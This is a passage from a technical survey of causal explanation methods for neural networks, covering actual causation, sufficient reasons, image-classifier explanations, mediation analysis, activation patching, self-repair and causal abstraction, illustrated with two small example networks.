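The contingency makes no difference here, because changing some inputs doesn't affect the others. It matters when variables depend on one another. In Halpern's main example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw isn't one, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether he throws or not.

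The 2001 and 2005 versions also allowed contingencies that never happened. In the example networks, we could first set c to 0, which leaves the output at 1, and then flip the output by changing a alone. Under these versions, a = 1, b = 1 and c = 1 are each a cause by themselves. Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the new definition is a cause under the old ones.

He also admits he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and defends his own as useful. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) proposes a rival definition, under which a value is a cause if it belongs to a good sufficient explanation that would fail if another value replaced it. Under this definition, c = 1 is again a cause by itself, because it guarantees an output of 1 and c = 0 does not.

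Responsibility, which Halpern introduced with Hana Chockler, turns these verdicts into a score. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, defines it for classifiers with yes/no inputs as

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other inputs we have to change before the input in question makes a difference. An input that flips the prediction by itself scores 1, and an input that needs two other changes first scores 1/3. At a = b = c = 1, each of the three inputs needs one other change, so each scores 1/2. The score therefore gives no hint that c could have produced the output alone.

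### Sufficient reasons

Another way to explain a prediction is to find a sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other inputs are. At a = b = c = 1, the sufficient reasons are {c} and {a, b}.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) compares sufficient reasons with contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while all other inputs stay the same. If the inputs don't influence each other, contrastive explanations are the same as actual causes among the inputs.

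In the example, each actual cause contains at least one input from every sufficient reason. The cause {a, c} includes a from {a, b} and c from {c}, and {b, c} includes b and c. Removing any input from either cause would break this property, so both are minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that this holds in general and that, conversely, the sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations.

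The theorem holds because changing a set of inputs can flip the prediction exactly when the remaining inputs don't guarantee it. This happens exactly when the remaining inputs contain no complete sufficient reason, which means that the changed set includes at least one input from every sufficient reason. The theorem assumes that the inputs can take any combination of values and that we can write the classifier exactly in logic. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds the corollary that an input belongs to some sufficient reason if and only if it belongs to some contrastive explanation, so the two kinds of explanation identify the same inputs as relevant but group them differently.

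According to *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the theorem has led to efficient algorithms for listing both kinds of explanation. It is also useful for checking lists made by hand. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a small decision tree that predicts someone will read an item if it is short and either the thread is new or the author is known, and will skip it otherwise. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, they list {short, new thread} as the only sufficient reason, but {short, known author} guarantees the same prediction. By the theorem, there must be two sufficient reasons, because the contrastive explanations, {length} and {thread, author}, have two minimal hitting sets.

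The theorem builds on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, which Bertossi connects to actual causes. One of Bertossi's examples is a circuit that should compute (a AND b) OR c, the function of both example networks, but outputs 0 when a and c are 1 and b is 0. A fault in the OR gate alone is enough to explain this output, so the OR gate has responsibility 1. The AND gate has responsibility 0.

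When inputs influence each other, the match between actual causes and sufficient reasons can fail. Strobel and colleagues give the example of a high-risk loan applicant who has high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, but neither a high income nor negative cashflow. If the five features are independent, there are three actual causes: {income, expenses}, {income, exposure} and {expenses, exposure}. The sufficient reasons happen to be the same three sets. But in the paper's causal model, giving this applicant a high income also removes the high expenses, so income is an actual cause by itself, even though the sufficient reason {expenses, exposure} doesn't contain it.

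### Covering parts of an image

Checking every set of pixels in an image is impossible, because a 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels and each additional pixel doubles the number of sets. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) present ReX, an approximate method that needs only the classifier's outputs. They treat pixels as causally independent, because hiding one pixel of a photograph doesn't change the others.

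Chockler and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that still gets the original label when a fixed masking value replaces every other pixel. For the example networks, with 0 as the masking value, the explanations are {c} and {a, b}. These are the sufficient reasons, whereas the actual causes of the output were {a, c} and {b, c}. They also prove a link to Halpern's definition, but for a different outcome. If the fully masked image gets some other label, the absence of the explanation's pixels is an actual cause of that image not getting the original label. Such an explanation is also weaker in general than a sufficient reason, since it has to work for only one masking value and not for everything the hidden pixels might show.

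To rank pixels, they define sufficient responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the pixel. Unlike ordinary responsibility, it singles out c in the example:

| Score at a = b = c = 1 | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing the input alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value with a baseline of zeros | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
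| Sufficient responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

ReX estimates this score for image regions and then builds an explanation from it:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of visible and masked rectangles.
3. Score each rectangle by the smallest combination that needs it to keep the label. If two rectangles are necessary together, each scores 0.5.
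4. Divide the high-scoring rectangles into four again, keeping any necessary partner visible. Stop when the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels or all score the same.
5. Repeat with 20 random starting divisions and average the scores of each pixel.
6. Start from a fully masked image and reveal the pixels in order of their scores until the original label returns.

The printed pseudocode for step 3 counts masked rectangles instead, which would give both members of a necessary pair a score of 1, but the paper's worked example gives them 0.5, which matches the definition. The final set of pixels is always sufficient, because the last step tests it on the classifier, but it may not be minimal. The number of classifier runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas in an exact search it would grow exponentially.

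Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on four image collections. They ranked pixels with each tool, then applied step 6 to every ranking. The table lists the average share of an ImageNet photograph needed to recover the label, for three standard networks. Grad-CAM reads the network's internal layers, RISE masks random parts of the image, and KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values.

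| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX took about 6 seconds per image in total. In another test, researchers pasted black patches onto photographs without changing the label. For ResNet50, on average, 97% of a ReX explanation lay outside the patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools.

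ReX is designed to produce small explanations, so the table is a favourable test for it. A more independent measure is how fast the classifier's confidence rises as pixels are revealed in ranked order. ReX came first on this measure for ResNet50, but LIME beat it on all four collections for ViT. The paper's conclusion that ReX is superior on the standard measures is therefore too strong.

The opposite measure, how fast confidence falls as the top pixels are removed, can mislead when a prediction is overdetermined. ReX's ranking of the pixels in a starfish photograph does well on the first measure but seems to do badly on the second. The photograph contains four separate regions that are each enough for the label "starfish", so confidence stays high until most of them are gone. Chockler and colleagues conclude that a slow fall in confidence doesn't indicate a bad explanation.

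*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) extends ReX to look for several explanations of one image. Its tool, MultEX, places circular windows on the ranked image and enlarges or moves them until the visible part gets the right label. It then trims each window and keeps a set of explanations that don't overlap. An image can in principle have an enormous number of explanations. For example, if a classifier only checks whether at least half the pixels are green, then any half of the pixels in an all-green image is an explanation.

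For ResNet50 and 3,923 ImageNet photographs, MultEX found at least two separate explanations for 92% of the images, and most often three. Many of these explanations produce the label with low confidence. Requiring at least 90% of the original confidence reduced the share of images with two or more explanations to 48%, so overdetermination is common even under the stricter requirement.

Looking for several explanations can expose errors that a single one would not reveal. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and two of the three explanations contained part of the racket. The third was a piece of the player's shorts, which got the label with slightly higher confidence (0.25 against about 0.23). The network may have learned to associate tennis clothes with rackets, but the label may also be partly due to how unnatural a scrap of cloth on a blank background is as an image.

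### Searching for every cause

The entries on a loan application are causally related, even if pixels are not. Strobel and colleagues combine the network with a causal model of the applicants and compute all the actual causes of a prediction under Halpern's definition.

The main example is a high-risk applicant with high income, high expenses and negative cashflow. Removing the high expenses lowers the score from 0.66 to 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5, so high expenses are an actual cause. Removing the negative cashflow would lead to unsecured exposure, so it lowers the risk enough only if unsecured exposure is held at its actual value of "no". Halpern's definition allows this, so negative cashflow is also an actual cause, for the same reason as Suzy's throw. Actual causes are therefore unreliable as advice, since an applicant who corrected only the cashflow would still be high risk.

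The only sufficient reason is {negative cashflow, high expenses}. Strobel and colleagues argue that actual causes are more informative because this set doesn't show that changing either feature is enough to flip the prediction. But the set does show this if the entries can vary freely, since its minimal hitting sets are the two single features. It doesn't show the contingency that the cashflow change depends on.

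In an exhaustive search, each variable can be part of the candidate cause, part of the contingency, or free to follow its own equation. This gives up to 3ⁿ combinations for n variables, or about 23 trillion for 28 variables. The algorithm examines many contingencies at once:

1. Choose a candidate cause, starting with single variables, and switch it to the opposite value. Skip any candidate that contains a known cause, because it would violate AC3.
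2. Leave the role of every other variable undecided. Give each a range that covers both its actual value and the values its equation could produce.
3. Pass these ranges through the causal model and then through the network, which yields a lower and an upper bound on the score.
4. If both bounds are at or above 0.5, discard this group of contingencies, because none of them flips the prediction. If both are below 0.5, the candidate is a cause.
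5. If 0.5 lies between the bounds, pick an undecided variable and split the group in two. In one half the variable follows its equation, and in the other it keeps its actual value. Return to step 3 for each half.

To pass ranges through the causal model, the algorithm replaces logic with arithmetic that gives the same results for 0 and 1. For example, "x AND y" becomes xy, and "x OR y" becomes x + y − xy. In the network, a ReLU unit turns a range from l to h into a range from max(0, l) to max(0, h). If b and c are 1 in network A and a can be anything from 0 to 1, then h1 lies between 0 and 1, h2 is 1, and their sum lies between 1 and 2. The output is 1 throughout, so the algorithm doesn't need to check the values of a separately.

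One split on unsecured exposure is enough to determine whether the applicant's negative cashflow is a cause. High income needs more splits because its first bounds, 0.08 and 1.00, are too far apart to decide. After splits on cashflow and expenses, all four groups stay at or above 0.5, so high income isn't a cause by itself. The algorithm also keeps searching after its first success to find the smallest contingency for each cause. Strobel and colleagues prove that it finds every actual cause, and it agreed with exhaustive search in every test that both completed.

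They tested it on randomly generated causal models, with nine runs for each model size and a limit of 180 seconds per run. It completed every run with up to 28 variables, and the median time at 28 was 34.5 seconds. A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables, and all of them did at 34. Exhaustive search worked only up to 20 variables, where its median time was 92 seconds, compared with 5.8 for the algorithm. Network size had little effect. With ten variables, going from 96 to 8,160 hidden units raised the median time from 3.9 to 4.4 seconds. The algorithm is therefore limited by the number of inputs, and images have far too many for it to handle.

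Of the 115 runs that finished, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one and 18.3% had none. A run had no cause if no permitted change could move the score by more than 0.3, the threshold in these tests. So an explanation that names one cause would have been incomplete in most runs. But a full list can be unwieldy. In the food-aid network, each of the 11 distinct household profiles that the network flagged for review had 18 to 96 minimal causes.

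Treating the inputs of that network as independent produced 1,118 causes across the 11 profiles. Of these, 14.9% were spurious and only 14.8% exactly matched a cause found with the causal model. The random tests suggest that the rest flip the prediction but are larger than necessary. About three quarters of the causes found under independence in those tests were of this kind, because changing one variable would have changed others along with it.

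The method needs someone to supply a causal model. The food aid model leaves out deductions, state waivers and special households, and it includes variables that no one can change directly, such as "eligible". The method also requires every variable to be yes/no. With a continuous variable such as income in dollars, the list of alternatives to search would no longer be finite, and researchers would have to decide which changes to consider and what counts as a minimal change.

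### Averaging over contingencies

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with sampling, which also lets it handle continuous variables and chance. In the main example, a bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, because the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her if she were a man, and would have rejected her without checking if her credit were good.

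Halpern's definition gives a more sensible answer. Alice did not in fact fail a credit check. If we hold that fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is an actual cause. Her credit is not a cause under any contingency. Shapley values divide the blame roughly equally between her gender and her credit.

Under Halpern's definition, one suitable contingency is enough to make something a cause, whereas the new score, called probabilistic causal impact, averages over many contingencies. A computer repeatedly draws a candidate cause, a set of variables to hold at their actual values, and alternative values for the candidate. It then simulates whether the outcome persists when the candidate keeps its value and whether the outcome changes under the alternative. For Alice, gender scores higher than credit. If the simulation never holds any variables fixed, credit wrongly scores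 higher. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a candidate's score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. The scores also agreed with Halpern's definition in all ten of their checks on a synthetic model.

An average can also express degrees of causation. Suppose someone drops a lit match beside a petrol pump and starts a fire. Someone else drops a match two hundred feet away, and it sets a passing squirrel's tail alight. The squirrel runs to the petrol station and starts a fire there. Both matches are actual causes, but the second person seems less responsible. If the average gives little weight to unlikely contingencies like the squirrel's route, the second match gets a lower score.

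However, the analyst chooses the weights, so two analysts can get different scores for the same prediction. Sampling may also miss a rare but important contingency, and in the worst case finding it takes as much work as an exhaustive search. The method also needs a fitted causal model that can simulate counterfactuals, and Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that many models can fit the same data equally well.

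## Treating a network's internal units as causes

None of the measures so far can tell network A from network B, so the next step is to study their hidden units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach popular from 2016 to 2019, in which researchers trained small classifiers to predict properties such as sentence length from the values in a layer. If a classifier succeeds, the layer contains the information, but finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

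### Early causal graphs of image classifiers

A network's own causal graph is exact, but "neuron 4,017 caused the label" is not a useful explanation for a person. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, therefore built a smaller graph out of concepts. They trained an autoencoder, a small network that compresses values and reconstructs them, at each of several layers of an image classifier. The training mainly penalised reconstructions that changed the classifier's output, but it also favoured sparse, spatially smooth compressed values. They treated each channel of compressed values as a concept.

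They then set concepts to zero at random, each with probability 0.1, and recorded the effects on later concepts and the label. They classified each concept's average value as "low" or "high" and fitted a causal graph in which every concept depends only on those in the previous layer. They intervened on compressed values because raw values are strongly correlated, so changing a few could create a combination that no image would produce.

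The effect of setting a concept to a value is

P(label | do(concept = value)) − P(label)

and the expected effect averages this over the values the concept is likely to take. In a pedestrian detector, the strongest concept had an expected effect of 0.175. A concept that seemed to stand for a person's outline had 0.097, and one that seemed to stand for feet had 0.0007, so the detector apparently hardly needs to see feet. The names are guesses that Harradon and colleagues made by looking at images with similar values for the concept.

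In *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference* (2018), Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues built a causal graph from convolutional filters, small pattern detectors that a network applies all over an image. They reduced each filter's response to a single number, its overall size, and used regression to predict it from the numbers for the previous layer. The data included runs in which they set a random 10% of a layer's filters to zero. To check the result, they classified images with the causal model alone.

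| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the causal model |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| ResNet32 | 92.4% | 72.7% |
| LeNet5 | 70.6% | 83.0% |

The figure for LeNet5 shows that the causal model isn't a faithful copy of the network, because the model must be right on at least 12.4% of the images where the network is wrong. Narendra and colleagues nevertheless call these figures satisfactory. When they kept only one yes/no value per filter, the best equations predicted individual filters with 98.7% accuracy on average, but the whole model classified images worse than chance.

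"Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference" uses a causal model of VGG19 to estimate how much accuracy would fall if each filter were set to zero, and ranks the filters by the result. But anyone who has the network can measure the fall exactly by setting the filter to zero in the network itself, as most later work does.

### Effects that pass through a unit

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the units of a language model as mediators, like the aspirin in Pearl's example. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that predicts the next word of a text. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1.

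Let y(x, z) be the outcome when the input is x and the mediator has the value z, and let z(x) be the value the mediator normally takes on input x. For a change from x to x′, the effects are:

- total effect = y(x′, z(x′)) − y(x, z(x))
- natural direct effect = y(x′, z(x)) − y(x, z(x))
- natural indirect effect = y(x, z(x′)) − y(x, z(x))

Vig and colleagues divide each effect by the original outcome, y(x, z(x)), because the ratios vary so much between sentences. The total effect for the nurse is then 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

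Suppose a changes from 1 to 0 in network A while b stays at 1 and c stays at 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the total effect is −1. With h1 as the mediator, the direct effect is 0, because the output remains 1 if a is 0 but h1 keeps its old value of 1. The indirect effect is −1, because the output falls to 0 if a is still 1 but h1 takes its new value of 0. The whole effect therefore passes through h1. The direct effect is only the part that does not pass through the chosen mediator. With h2 as the mediator, the direct effect is −1 and the indirect effect is 0, because h2 is 0 throughout.

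Changing c from 1 to 0 while a and b are both 0 changes the output of both networks from 1 to 0, but through different paths. In network A, the whole effect passes through h2. In network B, the change turns on both alarms, u1 and u2. With u1 as the mediator, the indirect effect is −1 because u1 alone is enough to flip the output. The direct effect is also −1 because u2 alone is enough too. The two effects add up to −2, which is larger in magnitude than the total effect of −1, whereas in Pearl's drug example they added up to less than the total.

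In GPT-2, the separate effects of attention heads, the components that move information from earlier words to later ones, roughly added up to their joint effect. Vig and colleagues tested the heads on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where "was caring" fits the stereotype and "was screaming" doesn't. They changed "she" to "he" and measured each head's indirect effect, the part of the change's effect that passed through that head. The gap between the sum of these effects and the joint effect ranged from 0.7% to 11.3% across model sizes. In the smallest standard GPT-2, 10 of the 144 heads had as large an indirect effect as all 144 together.

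About 4% of the neurons were enough to match the effect of all neurons together, but their separate effects added up to only 4.0, compared with a joint effect of 112.3. Testing neurons one at a time and adding up the results would therefore miss most of the bias.

### Copying values between runs

The indirect effect requires a value from one run to be present in another. Researchers call this operation activation patching:

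1. Run the network on an input and save the output. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on an altered input and save the values of the units.
3. Run it on the original input again. When the run reaches the chosen unit, overwrite its value with the one from the altered run, and let all later units compute as usual.
4. Compare the output with that of the clean run.

Such a copy is also an interchange intervention, a term researchers often use when they test a stated hypothesis about what the unit represents.

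In one example from *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023), the first text asks for the city in a story, and the second contains a story about Bob in Paris. The researchers copied the model's values at the last word, in a middle layer, from a run on the first text into a run on the second. The model then answered "Paris", combining the first text's question with the second text's story. This suggests that by the middle layers the model has processed the question but not yet looked up the answer.

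They repeated this on 15 tasks with 18 models of 125 million to 70 billion weights. In 98 of the 106 combinations they studied, the model kept at least 70% of its normal probability for the correct answer. They also used the method to protect Pythia-12b, an open model, from distracting text inserted into its prompt. Copying in the values from one trusted example raised its accuracy from 15.5% to 97.5%. Since they copied everything the layer holds at that position, the result identifies a stage of the computation but not the units responsible for it.

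### Cutting connections

Patching a unit changes what every later unit receives from it. A path intervention changes only selected connections. In network B, suppose c is 1 and a and b are 0. Cutting the connection from c to u1 turns u1 on and lowers the output to 0, even though c is still connected to u2.

Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, used path interventions to draw a separate causal graph for each class an image classifier can recognise:

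1. Choose a class, such as the digit 3, and start with the last hidden layer.
2. For each unit, set its connection to that class to zero and record how the class's score changes over many images.
3. Test whether the average change differs from zero at the 5% significance level.
4. If cutting the connection lowers the score, keep the unit as necessary for the class. If it raises the score, mark the unit as a distraction.
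5. Move back one layer and repeat, now cutting only the connections that lead to the units kept in step 4.

To check that the graphs don't depend on the size of the intervention, researchers ran 1,000 experiments that weakened connections by varying amounts instead of removing them. Between 98% and 100% of the units appeared in every experiment.

They then turned the graphs into saliency maps and compared these with the maps of up to eight other methods. When they added noise to the images, their own maps changed least in every experiment. However, a map that was the same for every image wouldn't change at all, so stability is weak evidence of correctness. A more relevant test is to cover the highest-scoring regions of an image and measure how far the prediction falls. On handwritten digits, their method did about as well on this test as the best rival, Excitation Backprop, and better than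 the rest.

Masking less than 20% of the units that mattered most for a class sharply reduced accuracy on that class in all four large networks tested, though masking the same number of units at random could also hurt accuracy. Masking the distracting units could correct wrong predictions without retraining.

Both this method and the filter ranking of Narendra and colleagues test one unit at a time, which is a problem when several units can do the same job.

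### Units that can replace each other

When a, b and c are all 1, both hidden units of network A, h1 and h2, are 1. Switching off either one leaves the output at 1 because the other keeps it there. Switching off both changes the output to 0. A researcher who tested each unit separately would conclude that neither matters.

Network B has the opposite problem. Its units are already 0 on this input, so setting either or both to 0 changes nothing. But forcing u1 to 1 turns on an alarm and flips the output.

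Researchers ablate a unit by overwriting its value to remove its contribution. Common replacements are zero, the unit's average over many inputs, and its value on another input (called resampling). The table shows the output of both networks at a = b = c = 1 under each choice, with averages taken over all eight inputs and resampled values taken from a = b = c = 0.

| Replacement value | A, either unit | A, both units | B, either unit | B, both units |
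|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Value on the other input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With zeros, the units matter in network A and seem irrelevant in network B. With averages, the results are reversed, but only narrowly, because u1 and u2 each average 0.25 and their sum of 0.5 barely reaches the threshold.

Halpern's definition of an actual cause allows any replacement value, so we don't have to choose one. The definition does distinguish the two networks when we apply it to the hidden units, because the only cause of network A's output is h1 and h2 together, while u1 and u2 are each a cause of network B's output.

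The direction of patching matters too. *Look Before You Leap* and most other studies copy values from an altered run into a clean one, which researchers call noising. Denoising copies clean values into the altered run and checks whether this restores the output. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show that noising can miss units joined by OR, and denoising can miss units joined by AND. The example networks illustrate both cases, with all ones as the clean input and all zeros as the altered one:

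| Copying one unit's value | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Noising: from the altered run into the clean run | No change | Output falls to 0 |
| Denoising: from the clean run into the altered run | Output rises to 1 | No change |

In network A either active unit is enough, so the units form an OR gate. In network B both alarms have to be silent, so they form an AND gate. Chen and colleagues use both noising and denoising to sort the connections in a language model. A connection that matters only under noising belongs to an AND gate, and one that matters only under denoising belongs to an OR gate. If a connection matters under both, its contribution adds to the others. They found that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often link different functions that are all necessary. Testing every combination of units would also find the backups, but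 the number of combinations doubles with each added unit.

### Self-repair in language models

In network A, h2 has the same value whether or not h1 is on, but in language models, later components can change what they do after an earlier one is ablated. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

Researchers gave a language model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they measured how much every layer directly raised or lowered the logit of the model's top answer, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. They then replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, using 15 of them to average out the noise, and measured every layer's direct effect again.

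In a 32-layer network, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, they explained 92% of the variation in how later layers changed.

As a result, the damage from removing a layer often differed from the layer's direct contribution, and was usually smaller. One suggested cause had been dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random and so encourages backups. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model was trained without dropout. They speculate that training may occasionally break parts of a network even without dropout, which would also encourage backups.

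The compensation could also be a reaction to any large disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests this in an image model by comparing ablations with random disturbances of the same size, and reports that the compensation depends on what the removed block computed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to "react" at all. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then changed these core neurons by measured amounts. If a neuron has the value v, its dose is

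λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between its values on a statement and on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and Δ is the second value minus the first. A dose of 1 is the normal value, 0 is neutral, and −1 is the value for the opposite answer.

Suppose a neuron is 5 on the true statement in a pair and 3 on the false one. The midpoint is 4 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −4. This removes the signal for "true" and also pushes the neuron four times as far from the midpoint towards "false" as the false statement does. The dose also differs between pairs of statements, so an experimenter who sets neurons to zero doesn't control it.

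Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component r to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is its contribution at the neutral dose and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* calls these 52 counterweights. They pull against the core neurons in the intact model too, so weakening the core neurons weakens the pull, which looks like repair.

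The straight lines also predicted the results at doses not used to fit them. But the evidence doesn't fully support the paper's claim that self-repair has a single explanation. The 81 components came from a list of components selected for their connection to words about truth, and the main experiments cover only one task. In a separate test on GPT-2, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law.

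### Measuring and finding the backups

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the repair into parts. Their task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Some attention heads raise the logit of the right name, and others, called copy-suppression heads, lower it. After removing some of the helpful heads, they compute

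H = D − R − B − N

D is the removed contribution, and H is the loss that reaches the output. R is the part that weaker suppression restores, and B is the part that all other components restore. N accounts for the model's final rescaling of its values.

In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and other components for 0.51, so weaker suppression was clearly not the whole repair. Those other components may also have responded in proportion to the lost signal.

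Gupta and colleagues then compared models of different sizes from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data in the same order. They also held the responding heads at their normal values to measure how much worse the loss would have been if those heads had not responded. The table gives the results in logits.

| Model size (weights) | Contribution removed | Loss at the output | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with suppression heads held too |
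|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model repaired slightly more than it lost, mostly through weaker suppression. The two larger models repaired only about a third of what they lost, below the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found in a model of similar size on a different task. The backup heads in the 12-billion-weight model still helped, since holding them fixed raised the loss by 0.30.

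On this task, removing a head understates its importance much more in a small model than in a large one. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they stored the heads' weights at low precision, as companies do to make models cheaper to run. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. A compression method that looks harmless on a small model may therefore harm a large one.

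Self-repair also makes backups hard to find, because a backup may do nothing until something else fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant unit in every measurement of single units in the intact model. Their remedy is to ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components, and to rank candidates by

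effect after the removal − effect before it

In network A at a = b = c = 1, ablating h2 has an effect of 0 while h1 is present and 1 after h1 is removed, so h2 scores 1, whereas an irrelevant unit would score 0.

They tested this on GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. The right name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and removing the three main heads changes this lead by only 0.28. Earlier research had identified eight backup heads. The new score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model.

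As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, which did similar damage. The figure then fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing, so the score depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage. However, someone has to identify the main components before the method can look for their backups. The top of the ranking also contains some false alarms, because only 8 of the 141 candidates are known backups.

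Removing part of a network does not always uncover a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the connections that four language models use to process whether something is alive. The researchers removed the connections they found and ran the same search on what remained. The best replacement it found reproduced almost none of the original behaviour. The search looked for compact sets of connections, so it could have missed a backup spread thinly over many.

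## Testing whether a network follows a proposed logic

Patching can show that the unit h1 carries the effect of a on network A's output, but not what h1 stands for. A researcher who thinks h1 stands for "a AND b" can express the network's proposed logic as a simple causal model and test whether that model is a causal abstraction of the more detailed network, meaning that it predicts the results of matching interventions on the network.

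### The procedure

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a test that works like this:

1. Write the proposed logic as a small causal model with at least one variable between the inputs and the output.
2. Match that variable to a part of the network, such as a unit or a group of units.
3. Choose two inputs, called the base and the source. Run the small model on the base, but give the variable the value it has on the source. The output is the prediction.
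4. Run the network on the base, but give the matched part the value it had on the source.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and count how often the network's output agrees with the prediction.

Steps 3 and 4 are both interchange interventions. Step 4 copies values just as activation patching does, but now the researcher has committed in advance to a particular output, which is often no change at all. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these predictions that turn out correct. With N possible inputs it is

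(number of base–source pairs on which the outputs agree) / N²

For large networks, researchers estimate it from a sample of pairs.

The hypothesis for the example networks is "compute S = a AND b, then output S OR c". The eight possible inputs give 64 pairs of base and source. In network A, we match S to h1. With base (0, 0, 0) and source (1, 1, 0), the hypothesis sets S to 1 and predicts an output of 1. In the network, h1 becomes 1 while h2 stays at 0, so the output is also 1. The other 63 pairs agree too, because h1 always equals S and the output step treats it as OR requires.

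Network B fails the test for every choice of units. With the same base and source, copying u1 or u2 alone turns off only one of the two alarms, so the output stays at 0 instead of the predicted 1. Copying both gives the predicted output for this pair, but not for base (0, 0, 1) and source (0, 0, 0). There the hypothesis predicts 1 because c is still 1 in the base, but the network outputs 0 because both copied alarms are on.

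| Part matched to S | Agreement on all 64 pairs | Agreement on the 12 pairs where the output should change |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, h1 | 64 | 12 |
| Network B, u1 | 44 | 4 |
| Network B, u2 | 44 | 4 |
| Network B, both units | 40 | 9 |
| Network B, nothing copied | 52 | 0 |

The last row shows that raw accuracy can mislead. Leaving network B alone scores 81%, more than any real match, because the hypothesis predicts no change for 52 of the 64 pairs. Geiger and colleagues therefore paid special attention to pairs for which the intervention should change the output.

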